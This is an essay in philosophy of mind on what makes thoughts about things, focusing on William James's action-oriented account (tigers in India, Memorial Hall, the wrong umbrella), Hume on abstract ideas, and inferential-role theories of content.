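# Action-oriented theories of intentionality and the criteria for real mental content

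## What it takes for a thought to be about something

A mental state has intentionality when it is about something. Suppose a woman on a train remembers that she forgot to lock the bicycle she left outside the station. The bicycle is now twenty miles away, and she cannot see it or act on it, yet her thought is about that bicycle rather than the seat in front of her or nothing at all. Philosophers of mind want to know what makes her thought about the bicycle. The term "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, which suggests aiming. Intentions to do something have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes, fears and memories.

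Modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano's *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". For example, whoever judges affirms or denies something, and whoever loves loves something. Brentano used the medieval term "intentional inexistence" for this feature and held that only minds exhibit it. Readers still disagree about whether the term meant that the object exists inside the mind or that it may not exist at all. A 1911 appendix, quoted at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, is clearer about whether the object must exist. Both things must exist for one to be larger than the other, but when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist while "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". Brentano therefore doubted that thinking of a thing was a true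 relation to it, and suggested the term "quasi-relational".

Action-oriented theories explain what a thought is about by what it tends to lead to. Very roughly, a woman's thought is about the bicycle she left at the station because it disposes her to have further thoughts about that bicycle, to ring a friend who lives nearby, or to hurry to the right rack when she gets back. A disposition is a readiness to do or undergo something in certain circumstances, and it can exist without ever being exercised, as it would if she fell asleep and rang nobody.

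### Content, error and borrowed meaning

The content of the woman's thought is that her bicycle is unlocked. Content determines how things must be for a belief to be true or a desire to be satisfied. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows how beliefs and desires differ. A customer carries a list round a shop, and a detective follows, writing down what goes into the basket. The two lists can match word for word. But if the basket doesn't match the customer's list, the customer has shopped badly, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has to correct the list. A belief is like the detective's list and a desire is like the customer's, though both can have the same content.

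A state can also have content without having an object. The name "Zeus" refers to nobody, but Speaks (2007) observes in *Intentionality* that it would be misleading to deny it intentionality for that reason, since it at least aims to be about something.

The woman may in fact have locked the bicycle, in which case her thought is false but still about the bicycle. This is misrepresentation, and many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. Smoke "means" fire in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, but smoke that comes from something else is not false. A thought can be false, so it must have a different kind of meaning.

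If she writes "my bicycle is unlocked" on the back of her ticket, the ink has content too. On the usual account of such cases, which Tim Crane gives in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998), the sentences in a book have intentionality only because a writer and readers interpret them, so their content is derived. A thought seems to have original content, which it has by itself. Something apparently must have original content, as David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains. If a sentence gets its truth condition from the mental states that speakers associate with it, and those states get theirs from further states that interpret them, the explanation never ends.

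Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp distinction between original and derived content because he holds that so-called original content is itself a product of natural selection. That alone would not abolish the distinction, since a thought could owe its existence to selection and still have content without needing an interpreter. But Dennett also holds that natural functions, like meanings, depend on someone's interpretation. If he is right, nothing has original content in this sense.

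### Five tests

From these points one can draw five tests for any theory of what makes a thought about something.

1. It must pick out one object or condition. The station rack may hold a second bicycle of the same make and colour, and the woman's thought is not about that one. General thoughts raise the same difficulty. Foxes in bad light sometimes make people think "dog", so a theory has to explain why that thought means *dog* and not *dog or fox in bad light*. Jerry Fodor's version of this puzzle is known as the disjunction problem.

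2. It must allow error. If every occasion on which a thought arises, or everything it brings about, counts towards its content, no room remains for the thought to be false.

3. It must allow for objects that are out of reach, and for objects that do not exist. People think about dinosaurs, and nineteenth-century astronomers thought about Vulcan, a planet they wrongly placed inside the orbit of Mercury. This test has something in common with the test of error. An older version of the entry on teleological theories of content in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* imagines a simple detector that goes into its "red" state when nothing red is there. That detector already presents an instance of red that does not exist. Thoughts of Vulcan need more explaining than this, but it is a start.

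4. It must not assume content in order to explain content. Nobody learns why a thought means that Colleen has measles from hearing that the thought is about Colleen's having measles. Paul Grice explained what speakers mean by the effects they intend to produce in an audience, which may be correct about speech, but it leaves the content of the intentions unexplained. A philosopher who takes aboutness to be a basic feature of the world can refuse this test. Most action-oriented theorists cannot, because they offer dispositions as the explanation.

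5. The content must belong to the system and not to its interpreters. A driver can read the fuel gauge in a car, and the needle's position is about the petrol, but only, it seems, because people built and use the gauge that way. Sprevak, reviewing William Ramsey's work on representation in cognitive science, lists content of the non-derived kind as one of two conditions for a mental representation. The other is that the state has a causal role.

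### Resemblance and causal history

The oldest answer to the content problem is that a thought is about what it resembles. John Locke and David Hume took ideas to be images of the things that had produced them in the mind, so the woman's thought would be about her bicycle because her mental picture looks like it. But a picture can resemble many things it isn't about. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* recounts that a picture of a man walking up a hill equally resembles a man walking backwards down it, and a picture of Gandhi resembles everyone who looks like Gandhi. The bicycle would also resemble the thought, but it is not about the thought. Some philosophers replaced pictures with descriptions, which can single out one thing. But people often think of things they could describe only vaguely or would describe wrongly.

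Causal-history theories hold that a thought is about what gave rise to it, rather than what it resembles. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper revived interest in these theories, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy rather than of her identical twin, Trudy. The answer has to be that Judy played the right part in producing it. Similarly, the woman's thought would be about her bicycle because that bicycle, and not another on the rack, gave rise to her memory. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke defended accounts of this kind for concepts and names. These accounts deal well with look-alikes and with thinkers who have false beliefs about the thing they are thinking of, but they have more trouble with error. Suppose that a small fox causes Joan to think that there is a cat. If a thought means whatever causes it, her thought means *cat or small fox*, and she has made no mistake. The light reaching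 her eye and the pattern on her retina also help cause the thought, so the theory has to explain why it isn't about them. It also has to explain how anyone can think about Vulcan, which doesn't exist and so never caused anything.

Defenders of causal theories have tried to count only some causes, such as those that operate in normal conditions or those that a state has evolved or been trained by learning to indicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no proposal has won general agreement, and each risks assuming the content it is meant to explain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further difficulty for theories that rely on evolved functions: a system might have the right internal organisation but the wrong history, and large language models did not evolve at all. A theory that lets learning confer functions can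 deal with this difficulty more easily.

### What a thought leads to

Action-oriented theories explain what a thought is about by the actions it leads to, rather than by its origin. Suppose that while the woman is on the train, a thief takes her bicycle and leaves an exactly similar one in its place. Her mental picture fits both equally well. The origin of her thought picks out the stolen bicycle. Its consequences seem at first to pick out the substitute, since she will ride that one away in the evening. But she also has a tendency to respond to correction. If somebody told her about the swap, she would go looking for the thief. An action-oriented theorist therefore has to explain which of her tendencies count. Answering "those that are appropriate to a thought about her own bicycle" assumes the content that needed explaining.

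Looking to consequences helps with the problem of the many causes. When a frog sees a fly, a signal passes from its visual system to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. The light, the retinal image and the fly all help cause the signal, but only the fly feeds the frog. Ruth Millikan therefore ties the signal's content to what must be present for the mechanism that uses the signal to do its job in the normal way, which in this case is food. Her theory is a hybrid, though, because what counts as the mechanism's job depends on what it did for the frog's ancestors.

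In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) calls theories that rest on evolution or past learning "backward-looking" and proposes that content depends instead on where a learner's error correction is heading. An animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When it hears no quacking, it revises the cues it relies on. The state's content is whatever the state would track better in the animal's environment after such revisions. Buckner anticipates the objection that this is circular, since error seems to presuppose content. He replies that the animal compares its present predictions with its present inputs, whose simpler contents come from earlier learning or evolution, and doesn't need to know where the revisions will end. This answers the objection for more sophisticated contents but leaves the simpler ones for another theory to explain. Revising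 an expectation is also not an action, so a theory can be forward-looking without making bodily behaviour the test of what a thought is about.

Anything a thought leads to is a candidate for its content, so action-oriented theorists must explain which of these things the thought is about. The woman's thought leads to her telephone and her friend before it leads to the bicycle, but it is not about the telephone or the friend. Rival theorists face the same kind of problem with a thought's many causes. Thoughts about non-existent objects are also hard for action-oriented theorists to explain. The thought of Vulcan led to reasoning and searching, but none of it ended at Vulcan, because Vulcan does not exist.

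### What a tendency could explain

The question "What makes a thought about something?" combines two questions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates. The status question asks why a state has any content at all. For example, why does a state of a woman's brain have content when a state of her liver has none? The content question asks why the state has the content it does, such as why her thought is about her bicycle and not the one beside it.

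Some philosophers doubt that the status question needs separate treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, in defence of causal theories, that if a theory gives sufficient conditions for a state to mean *dog*, then meeting those conditions also explains why the state means anything at all. This argument works only if the conditions do not already require the state to be a representation. Many theories begin "a mental representation means *dog* if…", so they assume an answer to the status question.

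The distinction matters because a tendency might play any of three roles. First, it might only be evidence of what someone is thinking. When the woman frowns and reaches for her telephone, a fellow passenger can guess what is on her mind, just as people recognise water by its look and taste without knowing what water is. Nothing follows about what makes her thought a thought about the bicycle. Second, a tendency might fix which content a state has, where something else, perhaps consciousness or the state's place in a larger system, has already made it contentful. Third, tendencies might be what makes the state contentful, so that a state with none of them would be about nothing. Only this last claim answers the status question, and it is by far the boldest. An argument that establishes one of these claims can easily be mistaken for an argument for another, since in ordinary life the same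 behaviour would fit all three.

The fact that a state produces behaviour is not enough to show that it represents anything. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) calls states "triggers" if they reliably cause a particular behaviour without representing anything. The beating of the heart sends oxygen round the body, but it would be odd to describe the heart as telling the blood to deliver oxygen. Similarly, when a nerve cell in the spine fires and a muscle contracts, Ward finds a cause but no command. She proposes that a state which directs behaviour represents an outcome only if it can help bring that outcome about through different behaviours as circumstances change. Her account concerns states such as desires and motor commands, while most action-oriented theories, she says, concern how states that carry information about the world guide behaviour.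 Her examples still raise a problem for those theories, because if reliably causing a movement is not enough for a command, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a belief.

Explaining what a thought is about by the further thoughts it tends to produce raises different problems from explaining it by the actions it tends to produce. A woman's thought about her bicycle may lead her to remember its broken lamp, wonder what a new bicycle costs, and conclude that she was careless. Someone lying still in the dark can have tendencies like these, and they extend to things nobody can act on, such as numbers and the distant past. But further thoughts have contents of their own, which may need explaining in the same way. Appealing to action seems to avoid this problem, because walking to a rack brings the woman to her bicycle whatever anyone thinks about it. However, the walk also brings her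 to the rack and the pavement, so the movement alone doesn't single out the bicycle. Describing the walk as fetching her bicycle does single it out, but already assumes an intention with a content. A theory that counts only action also has to explain how someone who cannot move can think about anything.

Theorists weigh the two kinds of tendency differently. William James, writing on what it is to think of tigers in India, counted thoughts, experiences and acts. Hume's account of how one can think of triangles in general relies on a readiness to call up further ideas, and Kripke's puzzle about the plus sign is a problem for any appeal to such readiness. Success semantics, which developed from Frank Ramsey's remark about a chicken, gives more weight to action. It holds that a belief is true in just those conditions in which the actions based on it would succeed.

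## William James on thinking of tigers in India

The American psychologist and philosopher William James worked for twenty-five years on how a thought picks out its object. He concluded that a thought picks out the object it "leads" to, meaning the thing that a chain of thoughts, experiences and acts starting from that thought would end in. At first he held the old theory that a thought is about what it resembles. He found cases it could not handle and repaired it over several papers, though some of the repairs don't fit together well.

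### From resemblance to operation

"The Function of Cognition", the earliest of these papers, was read to the Aristotelian Society in December 1884, printed in *Mind* in 1885, and reprinted in James's *The Meaning of Truth* (1909). It begins with a universe containing only one momentary feeling, say of a fragrance. The feeling knows nothing, because there is nothing else to know. James then supposes that a god adds a real fragrance that resembles the felt one. He holds that an onlooker who believes in the real fragrance may take the feeling to know it, although the feeling itself has not changed.

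If the god makes several fragrances, the feeling resembles them all equally, so resemblance can't settle which one it is about. We can tell which target a gun points to when the gun breaks it, and James wanted an equally plain sign for feelings. He found it in action. Suppose a man dreams of somebody's death and that person dies at the same moment. If he has only one such dream, gets many details wrong and does nothing about it, everyone will call it a coincidence. If he has such dreams constantly, gets every detail right and acts on them before his neighbours have heard the news, people will begin to credit him with clairvoyance. And if he could change the events by dreaming them differently, nobody could doubt that he and his critics were dealing with the same events.

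James concluded from this that a feeling knows whatever reality it both resembles and directly or indirectly operates on. A feeling that resembles something without operating on it is a dream, and one that operates on something without resembling it is an error.

James described his paper as descriptive psychology, an inquiry into the marks common sense uses to tell mental states that are knowledge of something from those that aren't. The dreamer's neighbours need to see him act before they will believe him, so his actions are good evidence of what his dreams are about. But it doesn't follow that the dreams were about nothing before he acted. James later made that stronger kind of claim, for which he needed another argument.

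James saw that the rule also leaves out most thinking. He opened a book at random, read that Newton saw God's handiwork in the heavens as plainly as Paley saw it in the animal kingdom, and tried to catch what had gone through his mind. For Newton he found the corner of a curly wig, for Paley a small dark leather book, and for the animal kingdom perhaps the steps of a museum. "God" and "heavens" were only words. Hardly any of this resembled what the sentence was about, and none of it affected Newton or the heavens. But he could have fetched Paley's book or found a portrait of Newton to show a doubter what he meant, so he changed the rule. A perception still has to resemble its object and operate on it, but a thought knows a reality if it "actually or potentially terminates" in such a perception, or in one that has some other connection with the reality or its context. The thinker reaches that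 perception by following up the thought's "fringe", the dim sense of where it is heading.

The words "potentially" and "some other connection" make the new rule far broader than the old one. When James reprinted the paper, he wrote that he had overemphasized resemblance, and also operating on the object itself, since people often operate on related things instead.

James left one inconsistency in his account. He had written that "a feeling feels as a gun shoots", meaning that it hits and knows whatever is there, and goes off into the blue if nothing is. O'Shea (2019), in *William James on Percepts, Concepts, and the Function of Cognition*, objects that this makes an isolated feeling directed by its own nature. Two pages later, James argues that only practical consequences give a feeling its direction. O'Shea is right that James can't hold both views, and everything James wrote afterwards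 relies on the second.

### The tigers

In *The Tigers in India*, an extract from his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, James (1895) asked what it is for his audience's thought of the tigers in India to point to the tigers. Most of the audience would have said that their thought did this, and the scholastic philosophers would have said that the tigers had "intentional inexistence" in the audience's minds. His answer was that the pointing is a series of further thoughts and movements that would lead, if followed out, to the tigers' surroundings or to the tigers themselves. On his account, the image in someone's head is connected to the animals in the jungle only by this series, which the world between them supplies.

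He then listed what the pointing consists in. His list mixes tendencies to think with tendencies to act:

| What James lists | Thinking or acting? | Does it take bodily action on a tiger? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental associates (the further thoughts that follow) | Thinking | No |
| Motor consequences (the movements that follow) | Acting | Not usually; reaching for an atlas would count |
| Rejecting a jaguar that somebody presents as a tiger | Thinking | No, and no tiger need be there |
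| Accepting a real tiger as a tiger | Thinking | No, though a tiger must be in view |
| Making statements that don't contradict truths about tigers | Thinking, then speaking | No |
| Sailing to India, hunting tigers and bringing back the skins | Acting | Yes |

A person could reject the jaguar with a word, a shake of the head or a silent judgement. Only the voyage requires anyone to do anything to a tiger, and James introduces it with the word "even", as something that happens "if we take the tigers very seriously". Although he is known for tying thought to practice, in this passage he ties it to whatever follows from it, and a person could do most of what he lists while sitting in a chair.

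Some of the marks are better than others. Consistency with the truths about tigers is a very weak mark, because the statement that Oslo is in Norway is consistent with all of them. It is also too strict, since a child who believes that tigers eat grass contradicts one of those truths but is still thinking of tigers. Rejecting a jaguar is a better mark, because it separates tigers from the animals that people are most likely to confuse with them. The list is more convincing as a whole than item by item, because it is hard to imagine someone with all six tendencies who was thinking about something else.

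Most of James's audience would never sail to India, and he addressed this in a footnote about a stone in one field that fits a hole in another. The stone fits even if nobody ever carries it to the hole, because "fits" is only a name for what may happen if somebody does. Likewise, to say that someone knows the tigers is to say what may follow. This makes James's theory one about dispositions, and O'Shea reads it as a theory of our readiness to act and infer appropriately. But the stone fits because of the shape it has now, so one can ask what the thinker has now that corresponds to the shape. In the preface to *The Meaning of Truth*, James wrote that the truth of an idea means its workings, or else whatever in the idea sets up those workings by ordinary psychological laws. If the same goes for aboutness, a thought can be about tigers when someone has it, whether or not anything comes of it.

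A chain that leads to a tiger ends when somebody sees one, and James explained seeing differently. When a reader looks at a sheet of white paper, he held, the paper seen and the seeing of it are one thing under two names, so neither has to point to the other. He limited this to the reader's private view. If the paper is also something that other people see, or that hides molecules, then knowing it "is a case of tigers in India again". His account of seeing leaves no obvious way for seeing itself to go wrong. If a visitor takes a waxwork for a live tiger, the mistake must lie in the thoughts that followed the seeing. O'Shea argues that James never found a satisfactory account of perception, and that he had to use the concepts he was trying to do without in order to say what a perception is of. Since every chain is supposed to end in a perception, this weakness affects the whole theory.

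### Memorial Hall and the hat

In a 1904 essay reprinted in *Essays in Radical Empiricism*, James (1912) imagined sitting in his library in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and thinking of Harvard's Memorial Hall, ten minutes' walk away. He may have a clear image of the hall, a dim one, or only its name, but these differences don't affect whether he means it. If a friend asks which hall he means and he can't say, or if the friend takes him there and he isn't sure that it's the right one, the friend may rightly deny that he meant that hall, however closely his image resembled it. But if he can lead the friend to the hall and tell its history, and feels on arriving that this is where his idea was leading him, then he did mean Memorial Hall.

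James thought the walk helps determine what he had meant, as well as giving evidence of it. Seeing the hall at the end of the chain confirms the idea and also "creates the function" of knowing. The idea was about whatever the chain turns out to end in, because the chain ends there. Jackman (1998), in *James' Pragmatic Account of Intentionality and Truth*, contrasts this with causal-history theories, which explain what a thought is about by its origin. For James, a thought is about the Washington Monument because the thinker, if asked to find what he was thinking of, would eventually track the Monument down.

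The hat example comes from a lecture that James gave in French. He has left his hat in the cloakroom. If it were on the table, he would reach for it. Instead, his thought of the hat will soon guide him to the cloakroom, where it will merge with the sight of the hat. The links in this chain are all short and nearly all bodily, so the hat is a better example than the tigers for explaining thought by action. It also makes the main objection easy to see. Jackman imagines that James comes back with the hat of his colleague George Santayana. If the end of the chain creates the relation between thought and object, then James was thinking of Santayana's hat all along and has made no mistake.

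James defended the claim that the end of the chain creates the idea's relation to its object by asking what practical difference it would make if the claim were false. Suppose an idea did reach its object by its own power, before anyone acted. The only result he could think of was that people's expectations and actions would turn in the right direction. His own account already provides for that, so he thought the rest of the dispute was about words. This will persuade only those who agree that a difference nobody could experience is no difference. His opponents can reply that the idea leads to the hall *because* it is about the hall, and that James has discarded this explanation. He could answer that habit and association explain the walk well enough. But they explain every step equally, including the ones that took him past the corner shop, and something has to make the hall the end. James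 appealed to a feeling of "fulfilled intention" on arrival, but people can have that feeling in front of the wrong building.

### Taking the wrong umbrella

James had discussed a mistake of this kind in a footnote to the 1885 paper. In his example, he picks up your umbrella, meaning to take his own. His idea operates on your umbrella but resembles his own more completely. He concluded that he could not be said to know either umbrella and was "mistaking them both".

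When a man walks off with the wrong umbrella, the rule, taken literally, wrongly classes his idea as a dream, because the idea resembles his own umbrella but doesn't operate on it. In fact he was thinking about his own umbrella and failed to get it. James says that the idea operates on something it does not "intend". That gives the right answer, but intending is what the rule was supposed to explain.

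Commentators disagree about what a mistaken idea is about. O'Shea takes James to mean that an idea which operates on a thing without resembling it is not about that thing. Jackman (2020), in *James, Intentionality, and Analysis*, thinks that James agreed with his colleague Josiah Royce that nobody can be wrong about a thing without thinking of it. The footnote gives O'Shea some support. But failing to know a thing isn't the same as failing to think about it, and the rule leaves room for misrepresentation only on Jackman's reading.

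In his earlier paper, Jackman suggested a repair. An idea operates on whatever it leads someone to pick up, but it *should* operate on whatever it most completely resembles, and an error occurs when the two differ. This works if the umbrellas differ and the owner's memory is good. But suppose he remembers his umbrella as having a brown handle, when his handle is black and yours is brown. His idea now resembles your umbrella more completely than his own, so if he takes yours, this test wrongly implies that he has made no mistake. Jackman would point out that the man also believes he has carried this umbrella before, which is false of yours. That helps, but the belief is about one particular umbrella, and a theory of content has to explain what makes it about that one. The resemblance is also now the kind between a description and whatever fits it, rather than the kind between a picture and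 a thing.

Jackman argues that resemblance only limits where an inquiry may end, and that the inquiry itself settles whatever those limits leave open, so James has not gone back to the theory he started with. He imagines Edwin, who lives on an island where all the birds fly and nothing else does, and who calls them "aves". Then aeroplanes arrive. If Edwin first sees them in the air, he will call them aves and later decide that some aves are not alive. If he first sees them on the ground, he will decide that they are not aves and later conclude that some flying things aren't aves. So "ave" comes to mean *flying thing* in the first case and *bird* in the second, and nothing in Edwin's mind beforehand settled which. The example shows that later events can fix what a word will mean. It is less clear whether they also fix what it meant before the aeroplanes came, since one could equally say that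 it had no settled meaning on the point and then acquired one.

The umbrella case is different, because only one umbrella is the right one and the man's hand is on the other. A further tendency could pick out the right one without resemblance. When the man finds your name on the handle, he will bring the umbrella back and look for his own. Jackman relies on such tendencies in his later paper. Suppose someone sets out for Memorial Hall, stops at Eliot Hall and thinks he has arrived. The chain seems to have ended, but it hasn't, because later experience would change his mind. If no evidence would ever change it, Jackman's James has to say that he meant Eliot Hall, and Jackman doubts that it makes much sense to say he really meant anything else. That is hard to accept, because a stubborn man who points at Eliot Hall and says that this is the Memorial Hall his father helped to build is wrong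 about where his father worked. James could say that the man's other tendencies, such as going to the Memorial Hall archive to look for his father's name, count for more than his stubbornness. But then James would need to say which tendencies count for most, as would anyone who wants the woman's thought to be about her stolen bicycle and not the substitute.

### Paris, Caesar and the ether

If arriving at a thing creates the relation between it and a thought, then people who never visit Paris have never thought about it. James replied that they know it "virtually". He compared this to the way people are mortal all their lives because they will eventually die, and he said that most knowledge stays virtual. Jackman notes that the comparison is imperfect, since everyone dies but not everyone goes to Paris. James could have said instead that being able to get there is enough, and that arriving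 only shows what the thought was already about. He would have had to give up the claim that arriving creates the relation, but his account of the tigers doesn't depend on that claim.

A person may need help to reach the object of a thought. Jackman admits that he couldn't pick Memorial Hall out of a group of buildings, but in Cambridge he could buy a map or ask somebody. He can find his copy of Henry James's *Washington Square* because it is the only one on his living-room shelf, though he couldn't say how it differs from other copies. James had written that an idea leads to its object "through a context which the world supplies", and Jackman counts shelves, maps and people he could ask as part of that context. Two people in exactly the same state of mind could therefore be thinking of different things, because their surroundings would lead them to different objects. James accepted this in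 a manuscript note that Jackman quotes. This role for surroundings is the theory's best answer to the problem of look-alikes, since Jackman's would lead him to his own copy rather than to one on somebody else's shelf.

Nobody can travel to Julius Caesar, however, and critics have often called the past the worst problem for James's theory of truth. James answered that Caesar's effects and the effects of our own words can meet. Caesar wrote a manuscript, a modern reader owns a reprint of it, and the reader can say that he means the man who wrote *that*. The first half of this chain leads forward from the reader's thought to the book on his shelf. The second half runs back from the book to its author through the kind of causal history that rival theories use, so James's theory reaches the past only with help from those theories. Jackman would let James add descriptions such as "the author of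 *The Gallic Wars*", but he recognizes the risk that if somebody else wrote the book, the thought would be about the wrong man.

James's examples of things that nobody can perceive were another person's anger and waves in the ether, the medium that physicists of his day believed to carry light. Thoughts of anger lead to hurtful words and deeds, and thoughts of ether-waves lead to fringes of colour. Both, he said, take the thinker to the "very brink" of the thing. Jackman adds that people can act on what they can't perceive, for instance by calming an angry friend. This is convincing for anger, but physicists later gave up the ether. The thought of ether-waves had led to real colours even though there was no ether. James also said that in most cases "to continue thinking unchallenged" is a practical substitute for full knowledge, and Jackman uses this to cover things that nobody could perceive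 even in principle. But the thought of the ether also went unchallenged for a time, and the lack of a challenge does not show which object a thought is about.

James offers even less on objects that never existed. He held that there are as many Ivanhoes as there are readers of Walter Scott's novel, unless we count Scott's own Ivanhoe as the real one, which readers can trace through the printed book and the manuscript. That seems reasonable for a character in a novel, but the astronomers who looked for Vulcan had no author to go back to. They had only one another's calculations and a patch of sky with no such planet in it.

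### Definition or central cases

These objections do the most damage if James was trying to state exactly when a thought is about a thing, but Jackman argues that he wasn't. On this reading, James started with the clearest cases, in which somebody sees or handles the thing, and then extended his account to others. For example, a man with a mental image of a house follows a cow path and comes to the house. James called cases of this kind the "originals and prototypes". Thoughts about Paris count because they could become cases of this kind. Thoughts about quarks count because, like most thoughts about Paris, they lead to no contradictions. Each kind of case is linked to the one before, but they need not all share a single property.

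Jackman draws a comparison with Dyirbal, an Australian language that puts women, the sun and a stinging grub in the same class of nouns. In Dyirbal myth women are linked to the sun, the sun burns skin, and the grub's sting feels like sunburn. Pointing out that the grub isn't a woman doesn't refute the classification.

This fits the way James wrote, and it explains why he let his final rule end so loosely. If Jackman is right, Paris and Caesar are not counterexamples. But although speakers of Dyirbal can classify the grub however their language does, whether someone's thought is about Caesar doesn't seem to depend on how far it is convenient to stretch the word "about". Explaining why people extend the word leaves open the status question, which is why the thought has any content at all. A chain in which every link is a different kind of likeness could also go on almost indefinitely, so James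 would need to say where it stops.

James defended himself in much the same way against Bertrand Russell. Russell treated the pragmatist account of truth as a definition, and a definition can replace the word it defines. If "useful to believe" replaces "true", it could be true that God exists even though there is no God, which is what many critics accused James of teaching. James replied that Russell was treating "truth" and "meaning" like the mathematical terms "sin" and "log", which can always be exchanged for their equivalents without error, whereas the meaning of ordinary words depends on a changing context. This reply blocks the substitution but leaves open whether a useful belief in something that doesn't exist is true. In the preface to *The Meaning of Truth*, James said that the existence of the object is "in innumerable cases" the only reason why an idea works. This makes useful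 falsehoods unusual but doesn't rule them out.

J. B. Pratt, a more sympathetic critic, thought the pragmatists had overlooked something simple. Pratt wrote that an idea is true if "the object of which one is thinking is as one thinks it". Jackman replies for James that this takes for granted what needs explaining, which is what makes a thought about that object rather than another. Philosophers usually speak of beliefs that already have content, such as the belief that snow is white. James often meant something more basic, a string of sounds or an event in the brain, and he wanted to know how it comes to be about anything. He answered that an idea has associations, "motor as well as ideational", which it tends to call up one after another, and that reference and truth are relations found in what results.

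Jackman is right that the two men were answering different questions, and Pratt's sentence is a good account of truth for anyone who already has a theory of aboutness. But the same standard applies to James's tigers. Rejecting a jaguar means judging that it isn't a tiger, and making statements about tigers means using words that already have a meaning, so only a creature with contentful thoughts could do most of the things on his list. If James wanted to explain content from the beginning, he had to describe those things as bare sounds, images and movements, and then say why that particular series belongs to a thought of tigers.

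## Hume's triangle, Kripke's plus sign and dispositions to think further

Most of what James listed as pointing to the tigers was further thinking. David Hume had earlier used a readiness for further thinking to explain how someone who pictures one triangle can be thinking about triangles in general. He took it for granted that the mental picture is of a triangle, since he held that ideas are faint copies of what people have seen and felt.

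### One triangle for all triangles

Hume's *Of abstract ideas*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), begins with a dilemma about the general idea of a man. Either the idea represents men of every size at once, which would require a mind of infinite capacity, or it represents a man of no particular size. Most philosophers had chosen the second option. According to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, John Locke held that people form general ideas from particular ones by abstraction.

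Hume thought that nobody could have an idea of a line or figure without a definite size. A line's length is not a separate thing from the line, so nobody can think of the line without its length. He also held that ideas copy what the senses deliver, and nobody has ever seen a triangle without definite angles. Such a triangle couldn't exist either, and Hume held that people can't form a clear idea of something impossible. His case is not entirely convincing, because people can picture a speckled hen without picturing a definite number of speckles. But even a vague picture would leave open whether the thought was about triangles or about figures of all kinds.

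Hume's answer relies on habit. People notice that several objects resemble one another and give them the same name. After enough practice, hearing the name brings one of these objects to mind and revives the habit of calling up the others. The others are present "only in power", which means that the thinker is ready to bring any of them to mind when she needs it. Suppose she pictures an equilateral triangle and says that the three angles of a triangle are equal. Triangles with unequal sides immediately come to mind, and she sees that she was wrong. Her claim is true of the triangle she pictured, so she would have had no reason to correct it if she had been thinking only about that triangle.

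One picture can therefore serve several thoughts. Hume says that an equilateral triangle an inch high will do for "figure", "regular figure", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle". If someone with this picture in mind says that triangles have three sides, nothing comes to mind to contradict her, but if she says that *figures* have three sides, squares and circles do. Her experience before she spoke could have been the same in both cases. On Hume's account, the cases differed in what she was ready to call to mind and what she would have taken back.

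Hume gives other cases where people are ready to use an idea without picturing it fully. They have no adequate idea of a thousand in mind, but they can produce one using the decimal system when they need it. If someone says that the weaker side in a war always resorts to conquest, when he should have said negotiation, his listeners notice the absurdity without spelling out what "war" or "conquest" involves. James later held that people dimly feel this readiness as a fringe around the thought.

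Hume's account answers part of the content question. It explains what makes a thought be about triangles rather than figures in general, but not why a picture is about anything at all. Hume meant copying and resemblance to explain that.

The account also leaves unclear when a habit is defective. Hume admits that the right counterexample sometimes fails to come to mind, and he blames "some imperfection" in the mind's faculties. Suppose a boy's habit never supplies very flat triangles, those with an angle of more than 170 degrees. He may be thinking badly about all triangles, or perfectly about all triangles except the flat ones. Hume can call the omission an imperfection only if he already knows that the boy's word covers flat triangles. The triangles from which the boy learned the word won't settle this if none of them was flat.

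### Explaining content by inference

Inferential-role theories keep Hume's appeal to readiness but drop the mental pictures. On these theories, a thought has its content because of the inferences it takes part in. The word "and" is the easiest example. Someone who is ready to infer each half of *it is raining and it is cold* from the whole, and the whole from the two halves, is thinking a thought with *and* in it, whatever she pictures.

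Mendelovici and Bourget (2018), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, define a wider notion, functional role. An inner representation's functional role is all the causal relations it is disposed to enter into with other representations, stimuli such as light on the retina, and bodily movements. Most theorists count only some of these relations, usually those that correspond to correct inferences. "Long-arm" theorists also count relations to things outside the body.

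Defenders of these theories usually hope to answer both the status question and the content question. On their view, a thought about a bicycle has a place in a network of inferences, and that place settles what the thought is about. A state of the liver is about nothing because it has no place in the network. But they have to describe the network without mentioning content. If they count only the *correct* inferences, they need to know which ones are correct, and that seems to depend on what the thoughts mean.

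Adapting an argument from Hilary Putnam, Mendelovici and Bourget argue that even a full description of a thinker's inferences would not settle what the thinker's symbols stand for. Suppose Rex is a dog, Tibbles is a cat, and someone thinks in an inner language with the symbols REX, TIBBLES and DOG. On the natural interpretation, REX stands for Rex, TIBBLES for Tibbles and DOG for dogs. On a rival interpretation, REX stands for Tibbles, TIBBLES for Rex, and DOG for Tibbles together with every dog except Rex. "REX is a DOG" is true on both interpretations, and "TIBBLES is a DOG" is false on both. If the rest of the language is reinterpreted in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference stays valid, so the pattern of inferences fits both interpretations. Because a great many objects can be swapped, the pattern also fits interpretations much further from the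 natural one.

A long-arm theorist can reply that seeing Rex tends to produce thoughts with REX in them, and seeing Tibbles doesn't. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that links with the surroundings sometimes supply the wrong content. When people see red, they seem to see a vivid, warm quality, but their eyes respond to something like a surface's disposition to reflect light of about 650 nanometres. If these are different properties, a theory that bases content on what the eyes respond to gets the content wrong. Many philosophers would deny that they are different, and the objection is weak for thoughts about dogs and bicycles. The swapping argument still shows that relations among thoughts cannot fix content on their own.

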